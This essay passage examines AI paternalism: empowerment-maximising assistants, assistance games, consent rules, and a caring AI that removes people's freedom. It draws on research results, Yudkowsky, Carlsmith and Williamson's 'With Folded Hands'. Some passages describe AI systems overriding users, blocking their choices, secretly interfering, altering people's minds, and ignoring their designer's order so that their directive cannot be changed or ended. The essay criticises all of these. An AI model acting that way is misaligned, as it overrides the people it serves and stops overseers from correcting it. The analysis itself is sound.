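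### Measuring control in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005. For a person in state s, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is the sequence of actions she takes, S′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over all the ways she could mix her possible actions. I is mutual information, which is how much knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about the result:

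I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits.

Suppose the climber could spend the winter at home, on the dangerous route, on the easier hills or by the sea. She has one action for each place, and it always takes her there. Her action determines where she ends up, so H(S′ | A, s) is zero. H(S′ | s) is largest when she is equally likely to go to each place, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If an AI blocks the dangerous route and the sea, trying to go to either leaves her at home. She still has four actions but only two possible results, so her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

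If the AI instead ignored the climber and picked one of the four places at random, she could still end up in any of them, but her empowerment would be zero. Unlike questionnaires about how free people feel, this measure also detects secret interference, because it depends on what would happen if she tried to use her permit.

But the formula treats all distinguishable results alike, so it has the same flaw as counting options. Replacing the winter route with ten kayaking trips would raise her empowerment from 2 bits to log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits.

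### Helpers that do not know the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, made empowerment an aim for AI helpers. In their example, a robot could help someone down a hallway full of heavy objects by carrying her to the other end, but a robot that aims to raise her empowerment would clear a path so that she can walk there herself.

Their first test used a simulated person on a small grid, trapped by blocks that only the helper could move. A helper usually infers the person's goal from her movements. When she started in the centre and the helper knew her goal was one of two squares, inference worked every time. When the helper thought any square might be the goal, she reached it in half of the trials. In the failures, the helper guessed wrong and put a block on the real goal. She then waited next to it, which gave the helper no new information. A helper that maximised her empowerment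 succeeded in all 100 trials, but she took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when inference worked perfectly.

Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the flags. Computing empowerment was too slow, so they used a rough substitute and rewarded the copilot based on how much the craft's final position varied across ten random simulated flights. Players landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this copilot and 17 percent with one that lacked the extra reward. They said the first copilot made parts of the game easier, but their ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the two copilots once the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

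In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) rewarded a helper according to how many states another agent, the leader, could reach within a set number of moves. When the leader wanted an apple behind a door, a helper that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on the switch that kept the door open. In a game of tag, where the reward was a simpler estimate of the leader's choice, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, which caught it less often than when the helpers were trained on the leader's own reward.

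*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) extended the approach to more complex settings. It used "effective empowerment", which drops the maximum from the formula and measures how much influence a person's actual behaviour has. The helper was tested in Overcooked, a cooking game, alongside a program that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen the pair scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 when the helper acted at random, 39.2 when it tried to infer the player's reward, and 5.1 when it used the 2020 method.

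Myers and colleagues also proved that, if the AI looks far enough ahead, effective empowerment sets a minimum for a person's average reward. The proof assumes that her goals are spread evenly over all possible states and that she could eventually reach any of them. The climber wants one particular route, so a good average across every goal she might have had doesn't guarantee that the AI would help her climb it.

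In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write too much, and the programmer has to fix their mistakes. Ellis and colleagues cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that followed, up to each possible length. They trained the assistant on the longest continuation with a probability above 2^−η, where they chose η to set the threshold. The assistant learned to fill in predictable code and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make.

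In a double-blind study, 18 people worked on competitive programming problems with this assistant and with an untrained version of the same model that could write only short suggestions. Seventy-eight percent said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained version, and people accepted 8.1 percent of them, compared with 6.2 percent.

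This is closer to everyday help than the grids, but it protects decisions only when they are hard to predict. Ellis and colleagues suggest that assistants in other areas could automatically take actions that the person would predictably take. An AI that has read twenty years of the climber's letters could predict much of what she will do, including whom she will ask to climb with her, but she should still be the one to ask. Effective empowerment also cannot exceed the uncertainty about her actions, so if she has firmly made up her mind, it is close to zero even when she could take any flight.

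### Having options and using them

Landing a spacecraft ends the pilot's influence over where it goes. When Du and colleagues gave the empowerment reward too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover.

Franzmeyer and colleagues found a similar problem when they put the apple at the end of a dead-end corridor. The leader could reach it without help, but would have few places to go from inside the corridor. A helper that counted only the leader's next few moves, but cared about its choices over the long run, blocked the entrance. Counting moves further ahead solved the problem in that grid.

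Maximising people's empowerment wouldn't prevent paternalism towards those who choose to close off options for life. Someone who marries, takes a religious vow or gives away most of her savings may have fewer options for the rest of her life, and that may be part of why she does it. Myers and colleagues give the example of having a child, which leaves a family with far fewer choices of holiday. They say assistants should not "stymie families from having children", but an AI that maximised the parents' empowerment might have a reason to do so. It might also delay a wedding or block a donation.

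An AI that maximised total empowerment might stop the climber too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has 40 years to live, with 2 bits of empowerment (a choice of four places) in each, and that the route carries a 5 percent risk of death. Letting her go reduces her expected total by 0.05 × 80 = 4 bit-years. Locking the route for one winter leaves her three places, or 1.58 bits, and reduces the total by only 0.42 bit-years. The AI would therefore lose her permit, and would do the same at any risk above about half a percent.

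Under Dworkin's definition, this is paternalism if the AI acts because it believes that having more options is good for her. If it only aims for a high number, it isn't acting for her good, but she still loses the permit.

Some researchers are trying to improve the measure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that the 2005 definition ignores the limits of human reasoning, whether people achieve their goals, and how to combine the power of several people. For example, the definition could count a door as an option even if nobody would ever work out how to open it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose measuring people's long-term power to pursue many different goals, with penalties for inequality and risk. Their AI would maximise this only "softly", favouring better actions without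 always taking the best one. They cautiously judge that this approach may be safer than pursuing people's utility directly. It could make the AI less extreme, but a vow that closed off more goals than it opened would still lower the measured power of the person who took it.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI can also give one person more options by taking them from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in 400 randomly generated grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

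| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistant that maximised empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze anyone. Among the more capable assistants, the ones that protected the user's options did less harm to bystanders but still harmed them in more than a quarter of the grids. Some of the harm came from doing nothing. In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it would not help the user.

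Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment in 106 grids where serving only the user had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of the grids and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved less. The people in these grids were simple programs that never adapted to the assistant, whereas real bystanders might complain or find a way round it. Someone also has to decide how much each person's options should count, and some people should not have more power. *Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an AI that helps its user plan an attack is empowering him.

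### Asking, requiring consent or staying out

Instead of maximising options, an AI could try to learn what people want and ask when it is unsure. It could also follow a constraint against acting on people without their consent, or leave them almost entirely alone. The table shows roughly how an AI would treat the climber under each approach.

| Situation | Maximise options | Learn what she wants | Require consent | Stay out |
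|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the risks and wants to climb | Blocks her if the risk is high enough | Helps, unless it is confident that she doesn't really want to go | Leaves her booking alone | Leaves her alone |
| She wants to marry | May delay the wedding | Helps | Does not interfere | Does not interfere |
| She has not heard about an avalanche | Warns or blocks her | Warns her | May warn her | Says nothing |
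| She is unconscious with a broken leg | Rescues her | Rescues her | Depends on its rule for people who cannot answer | Leaves her there |

Researchers study the asking approach through assistance games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a human and a robot who take turns acting to achieve the human's objective, which only the human knows at first. They share a reward, so the robot benefits from learning what the human wants. Early assistance games had at most about ten possible goals, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰.

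This approach can protect anything the climber values, including commitments that close off options. But the AI asks her only while it is unsure what she wants. Suppose a wrong guess does 10 units of harm and interrupting her with a question does 1. Asking is worthwhile if the AI thinks its guess has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. After reading her letters, it might be 95 percent sure that she doesn't really want to climb, and it would then stop her without asking. It treats her answers as evidence about her objective, much as Groll's doctor treated the patient's refusal as evidence about what was good for her.

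The main harm this permits is therefore a confident mistake, such as when Du and colleagues' helper put a block on the goal. The AI still has to learn how people's behaviour reveals what they want. It also needs a way to handle preferences it can change, because the standard game assumes the objective is fixed. Sharma and colleagues suggest that AI systems could learn from people's long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction. This might discourage flattery, but an AI trained this way could still count the climber who became a kayaker as a long-term success.

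A consent rule would protect the climber's permit no matter how confident the AI was. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) describes an assistant that shares photos for its user and should make sure that the other people in a picture agree. According to the paper, everyone an action might adversely affect should ideally consent to it. The rule would also allow for vows and marriages because, as Pistilli and Trevelin point out, consent can create binding commitments as well as give permission.

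Taken literally, though, the rule would forbid almost everything. If the AI books the last seat on a flight for the climber, someone else misses out without agreeing to it. To apply the word "adversely", the AI would also need some idea of what is bad for people. Developers could avoid that need by specifying what belongs to each person, such as her body, money, messages and bookings, and forbidding the AI to interfere with those without her permission. The AI would then need to learn what belongs to whom, but not what makes a life go well. It would also need a threshold for risk, since almost any action has some chance of interfering with someone.

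AI agents make consent harder to manage because one request can lead to many actions. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that without a clear scope, a user's permission can spread to services and other agents that she never meant to authorise. Designers are therefore under pressure to define permission more precisely while asking for it less often. Even if they manage this, a consent rule still permits neglect, because it allows the AI to warn the climber about the avalanche but gives it no reason to.

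The third approach is the strict non-intervention that a participant suggested in the exchange between Christiano and Soares. The AI would treat people and their surroundings as a closed system, give that system some computing power and let it run indefinitely. This would protect people from an AI that slowly reshapes them, and the AI would not need to know what they want. But it would permit every harm that people suffer or cause without the AI's involvement, including disease, war and the avalanche. The participant acknowledged that a closed system can also endanger itself, as humanity is now doing by building AI.

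The AI would still have to learn which influences may cross the boundary around people. An honest weather forecast probably could, but a false one that keeps climbers at home should not. If the AI already runs the flights, it can't avoid affecting people, because it has to give the last seat to someone.

Such a world might also begin with an enormous intervention made without people's consent. Someone in the same discussion argued that a powerful AI would give up far fewer resources by preserving a minimal humanity than by leaving the Earth whole. If so, the AI might first move people somewhere else, perhaps into a computer, and then leave them alone.

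### Aiming at flourishing with permission

People might hope a powerful AI will do much more than avoid interfering with them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should also aim for AI that actively supports human flourishing, which includes things like health, satisfaction with life, a sense of purpose, good character and close relationships. The group, which includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compares current alignment research to twentieth-century psychology, which learned a lot about mental illness but much less about what makes a life good. Similarly, an AI that only avoids a list of harms may be safe without being much help.

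This makes something like welfare the target again, and Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that their approach "risks morphing into paternalism". An AI could hide its assumptions about the good life, push people towards a narrow set of values and justify this as for their benefit. Laukkonen and colleagues propose letting people and communities decide for themselves what the AI aims at. One person could choose an AI that simply follows instructions, and another could choose one that helps her live up to her long-term goals. They call this "consented guidance", as opposed to "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces the goals.

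The climber would be fairly safe with an AI that follows her instructions. But if she had asked for help with her long-term goals, the AI might decide that staying alive was one of them and claim she had agreed to let it lose the permit. She would need a way to say which decisions it may never make for her. It also matters which AI people get by default and how easily they can switch. Laukkonen and colleagues want many centres of oversight instead of one, which would make it harder for a single company to impose its idea of a good life on everyone. That would not settle what any one AI may do with the climber's bookings.

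How well this protects people depends on why they get to set the goals. If choosing one's own goals is one part of flourishing, an AI could trade it for enough health and friendship, as the parents in Darwall's broccoli example did. Laukkonen and colleagues seem to want something stronger, since they object to treating well-being "as a single objective to maximize". But if people's authority over their goals limits how the AI may pursue flourishing, that limit is what protects the climber. Developers would then face the same questions as with any consent rule, including how far permission extends, how much risk of interference is acceptable and what to do when someone cannot answer.

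## How good a future with care but without freedom would be

If none of these safeguards works, a powerful AI could end up looking after everyone without leaving them in charge of their own lives. Disease and poverty would be gone, and the climber would live to 150 but climb only easy hills. This future would look wonderful compared with one in which an AI killed everyone, but it might be only a small fraction as good as what people could have had.

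### What one missing part can cost

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards by which people revise them. He isn't asking for a future full of people like himself, and would be glad of a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thinks a future without that inheritance would be dull. His argument goes roughly like this:

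1. Human value has many separate parts.
2. Some of these parts are so important that losing just one would make the rest nearly worthless.
3. A mind that lacks one of them won't see this as a mistake, because it judges its goals by the goals it has.
4. So the missing part never comes back, and a mind powerful enough to shape the future will shape it without that part.

In Yudkowsky's first example, a mind with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might know which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings are supposed to be about something, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible.

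Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily find endless repetition pointless, because human boredom is a peculiar product of evolution. In his view, most possible maximisers would explore only as much as was useful, then keep repeating the best thing they had found.

An AI that had learned to care about people would already have much more of human value than most possible minds. How good its future would be depends on whether the other parts of human value depend on self-determination. Yudkowsky says that not every loss would be fatal. He includes "freely choosing" in a description of the civilisation he hopes for, but *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as his top three qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value. He calls making such a list a fool's errand, so the omission of free choice is only weak evidence that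 a future without it could still be good.

A simple formula shows what is at stake. Let W be the worth of the future if people ran their own lives completely, and S be how far they actually do, from 0 to 1. Then the future is worth

V = W × (1 − k + kS)

where k is the share of its worth that depends on self-determination. If people decide nothing, S is 0 and V is W × (1 − k). With k = 1 the future is worthless, and with k = 0.2 it keeps 80 percent of its worth. For consciousness, k would be close to 1. It is hard to believe that for self-determination, since relief from pain and an evening with an old friend are good even for someone who has no say over where she lives. But k could still be large, because losing control of one's life can damage many other good things as well.

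### A world of perfect servants

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947), small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town where a man named Underhill sells clumsier machines. The humanoids' Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They soon put Underhill out of business and tell him driving is too dangerous for humans.

The story, reprinted in the anthology *Doorway Into Time*, follows what this care does to Underhill's family. The robots take his wife Aurora's kitchen knives and sewing needles because they are sharp, her sweets because extra weight shortens life, and her novels because they are about unhappy people in danger. They also take his son's football and skates. On Wing IV, the planet where their inventor built them, the robots had already banned science and most active sports.

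Underhill's daughter Gay keeps her violin and plays better since the robots took over her lessons, but she gives up because she will never be as good as they are. Nobody stopped her from playing, so restriction can't be the only thing wrong with this world. A Kirkus review of a volume containing the story describes a world where the robots forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new. If that is right, the robots have removed the novelty that Yudkowsky thought so important, as well as choice.

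Williamson's story is fiction, so it is no evidence of what an AI would do. It is also a poor test of what losing freedom alone would be like, because the robots are bad at making people happy until they operate on their brains. Aurora, for example, is in tears because she can't have her sweets, and a more capable AI would know that she is better off with them.

Three variations give the robots a better idea of welfare. They could openly ban only activities that are likely to kill. They could ban the same activities secretly, by losing permits and closing roads for repairs. Or they could alter people so that nobody minded the bans. Theories of welfare judge these futures differently:

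| What makes a life go well | Open bans on deadly risks | Secret bans on deadly risks | People altered not to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Good, if the extra years outweigh the lost thrills | Better, because nobody resents the bans | Possibly best of all |
| Getting what one would want if informed | Bad for those who would still want the risk | Just as bad for them, even though they don't know | Good only if implanted desires count |
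| Several goods, including autonomy | Some autonomy lost, many years gained | People also misunderstand their own lives | Long, happy lives with much less autonomy |
| Informed and autonomous happiness | Can be good, if people are satisfied by their own standards | Contentment doesn't count if they would mind knowing | Contentment doesn't count |

If people have a claim to autonomy as well as benefiting from it, the robots wrong them in all three futures, even where the robots improve their lives.

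Many people could probably live with the open bans, which resemble helmet laws. But even a modest rule could ban more and more of what people do as the robots got better at keeping them alive. Suppose the robots ban any activity that would shorten a person's life expectancy by more than a week. For someone with 40 years left, the limit is about a 1 in 2,000 chance of death. If the robots then cure ageing and that person can expect another 10,000 years, the same rule sets the limit at about 1 in 520,000, which is lower than the risk from a year of ordinary driving.

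The secret bans come closer to one of Yudkowsky's ruined futures. The climber feels that she is running her own life when she isn't, much as the mind in his example feels that it has made a discovery when it hasn't. But her friendships and work are still real, so she has lost contact with only part of reality.

In the original story, the robots operate on Sledge, the man who designed them and has been trying to destroy them. He wakes up cheerful, with no memory of having made them, and says the robots are pretty wonderful, whoever designed them. Underhill is terrified and tells his robot he is perfectly happy and won't need an operation. A hedonist has to say that the operation probably did Sledge good. She can add that he doesn't suffer afterward, and that readers are horrified because they remember who he was before. Anyone who still thinks something terrible has happened to him has a reason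 to reject hedonism.

### Help that makes effort pointless

An AI's help could take something from people even if it left them every option. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky describes two ways that help from a much stronger mind could do this. The help may be so thorough that a good outcome no longer depends on what the person does, or people may rely on it so completely that they stop using their own strength, as some children do when their parents give them enormous trust funds.

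In Yudkowsky's example, an AI wants someone to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. She seems to have made 99.975 percent of the money herself, but if she had done nothing, the AI would have given her the whole million. He compares this with an AI that gives her a million whatever she does and leaves her to earn more if she can. The middle row below is an addition to his example.

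| What she earns | Total if the AI tops her up | Total if the AI gives a fixed million |
|---|---|---|
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The fixed gift is much larger, but every dollar she earns still makes her a dollar richer. With the top-up, her work makes no difference unless she earns more than a million. Yudkowsky concludes that the AI that gives the fixed gift helps her more and controls her future less.

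He accepts the odd consequence that how good the help is for her depends on how the AI decided to give it as well as on what she receives. He cares whether he gets a million dollars through his own efforts, though he wouldn't care who cured cancer or how. A commenter suggests a simpler explanation, that what matters is what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. Hiding the top-up from her wouldn't help, since people can want to steer their own lives and not just believe that they do.

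An AI could treat the climber this way even if she kept her permit. It could secretly make it impossible for her to fall, then let her attempt the winter route. She would reach the summit and think that her two years of training had got her there.

Yudkowsky tentatively suggests a remedy based on law. Courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict the legal consequences of their actions and plan around them. Similarly, a powerful AI could give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and otherwise leave them alone. People could learn and use these rules as they do gravity, because the rules would apply without exception. For example, broken bones might heal overnight for everyone, and the AI would pay no attention to people's decisions to climb dangerous things.

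One commenter doubts that the rules could stay simple. The improvements people want are complicated, so applying them might take an intelligent mind, and people would then be living under an alien ruler after all. A reply points out that judges also reason in complicated ways, but people can predict them by reasoning similarly. That wouldn't work nearly as well with a mind far cleverer than theirs.

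Stable rules also don't guarantee much freedom. A rule that nobody may enter the mountains in winter is completely predictable, so the climber could plan her life around it, but she still couldn't climb there in winter. The content of the rules therefore matters as much as their stability. An AI that never made exceptions would also let some people come to harm when it could easily have saved them.

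### Whose values would be safe

If small errors in an AI's values could ruin the future, small differences between people's values might do the same, a problem Carlsmith discusses in "An even deeper atheism". The closest thing he has found to a formal argument that small errors matter this much is extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong measure of value may agree well with the right one among ordinary options, but an agent that searches a far larger range for the highest score will find something extreme, where the two may no longer agree at all. For example, contentment is a fair guide to how well most people's lives are going, but the most contented person an AI could produce might be someone it keeps permanently drugged.

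Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that an AI's values have to be exactly right. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who points out that Yudkowsky's examples are particular kinds of small error. But he asks why the argument, if it works, would apply only to AIs. Some of his friends would be happy with a future that repeated the best experience forever, or a blissful one without contact with reality. By Yudkowsky's standards, these friends would destroy nearly everything of value if they got their way.

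Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that moral systems mostly agree about everyday cases like stealing from the poor but disagree wildly about extreme ones. Alexander jokes that utilitarianism would eventually fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. People might agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith says nobody has given good grounds for assuming they would. Without that assumption, someone who followed the argument all the way would trust only herself with the future, and not even herself a year from now, because a book or a love affair might have changed her slightly.

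He doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans, given complete power, would do far better than an AI that only wanted paperclips at not killing everyone and at making the future a nice place to live. If so, a future can be good despite some differences in values, and an AI that cared about people in every way except respecting their choices might still do a great deal of good. But this is weak reassurance about a real AI, which might also differ from people in many other ways.

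Carlsmith thinks much of the danger comes from imagining one agent that takes over everything and pushes its goals to the limit. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they live together partly because laws and rivals limit what they can do to each other. The climber's neighbours may think she is reckless, but they can't cancel her flight. A commenter adds that if it were bad in itself to share the world with agents who have different values, ordinary population growth would be bad too, which seems wrong. But Carlsmith warns that dividing power among many AIs won't help people if none of the AIs care about human welfare.

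### Compared with extinction and with life today

Let extinction be worth 0, the best free future 1, and a future with care but without freedom f. Suppose people could refuse a paternalistic AI and hold out for the best free future, with probability p of getting it and extinction otherwise. On expected value alone, they should accept the AI if f is greater than p. If p is 0.5, someone who thinks f is 0.8 should accept, but someone who thinks f is 0.1 should refuse.

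People who would call this future a great success are comparing it with human extinction. Billions of people who might have died would be alive, and most of them would be healthier and safer than anyone has ever been. Soares, who thinks an uncontrolled AI would more likely kill everyone, would presumably regard this as a very lucky outcome.

A future with care but without freedom is hard to compare with life today, because people's lives differ so much. A girl who dies of malaria at four never makes a major decision, and many adults have little say over their work or whom they marry. A caring AI might give them more years and more choices than they have now, even if it stopped them from doing dangerous things such as climbing mountains. A mountain climber who already has plenty of choices would lose some that matter to her. But people today can sometimes resist, outvote or outlive whoever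 restricts them, and they might not be able to do the same with an AI.

People who would call this future a terrible loss are comparing it with the best future, which has a value of 1. Both sides can be right, because if f is 0.5, the future is as far below the best one as it is above extinction. The calculation also treats freedom only as a benefit. Someone who thinks people have a claim to run their own lives might reject the AI even when f is greater than p, although she would be risking the lives of people who would have accepted it.

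### When nobody can object any more

An AI guardian would be much easier to accept if it were temporary. If an AI ran people's lives for ten years and made those years a tenth less valuable than they could have been, the loss would equal one good year. Over a billion years, the same shortfall would equal a hundred million good years.

Nobody would know in advance how far such a future would fall short, because the AI's concept of care could have faults that no one had thought of. People often discover such faults when someone refuses care. A patient who turns down an operation may show her surgeon that he has overlooked something she values. If she can't refuse, or her refusal changes nothing, the surgeon can keep making the same mistake.

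In Williamson's story, Sledge assumes that most people are grateful for his robots until a man crosses a radioactive wasteland to kill him. The man's hatred makes Sledge go and see how people live. He returns wanting to give them the freedom to take risks and bear the consequences, but he has built the robots' central brain to protect the Prime Directive from all human meddling, including his own. Once he threatens the Directive, the robots ignore his order never to interfere with him. They have also operated on the man who came to kill him, who now lies in bed saying how much he likes them. The operation made him happy, but it also removed the objection that had shown Sledge his mistake.

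The three variations differ greatly in how easily people could correct them. Under open bans, people know what they have lost and can argue that the robots ban the wrong things, though they still need some way to make the robots listen. Under secret bans, nobody knows there is anything to argue about, and if the robots alter people instead, the altered people don't want to argue. Yudkowsky warns that values can be lost for good because nothing remains that wants them back, and this would be true of the altered people. Open bans could lead to the same result more slowly, if children grew up without meeting anyone who had taken a serious risk and saw no reason to want to take one themselves.

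Extinction is permanent and leaves no one to correct it, so an AI that kept people from destroying themselves during a few dangerous decades might preserve more freedom than it took away. This defence works only if people can end the arrangement without the AI's agreement. But if the AI thought ending it would leave them worse off, its care for them would give it a reason to stop them.
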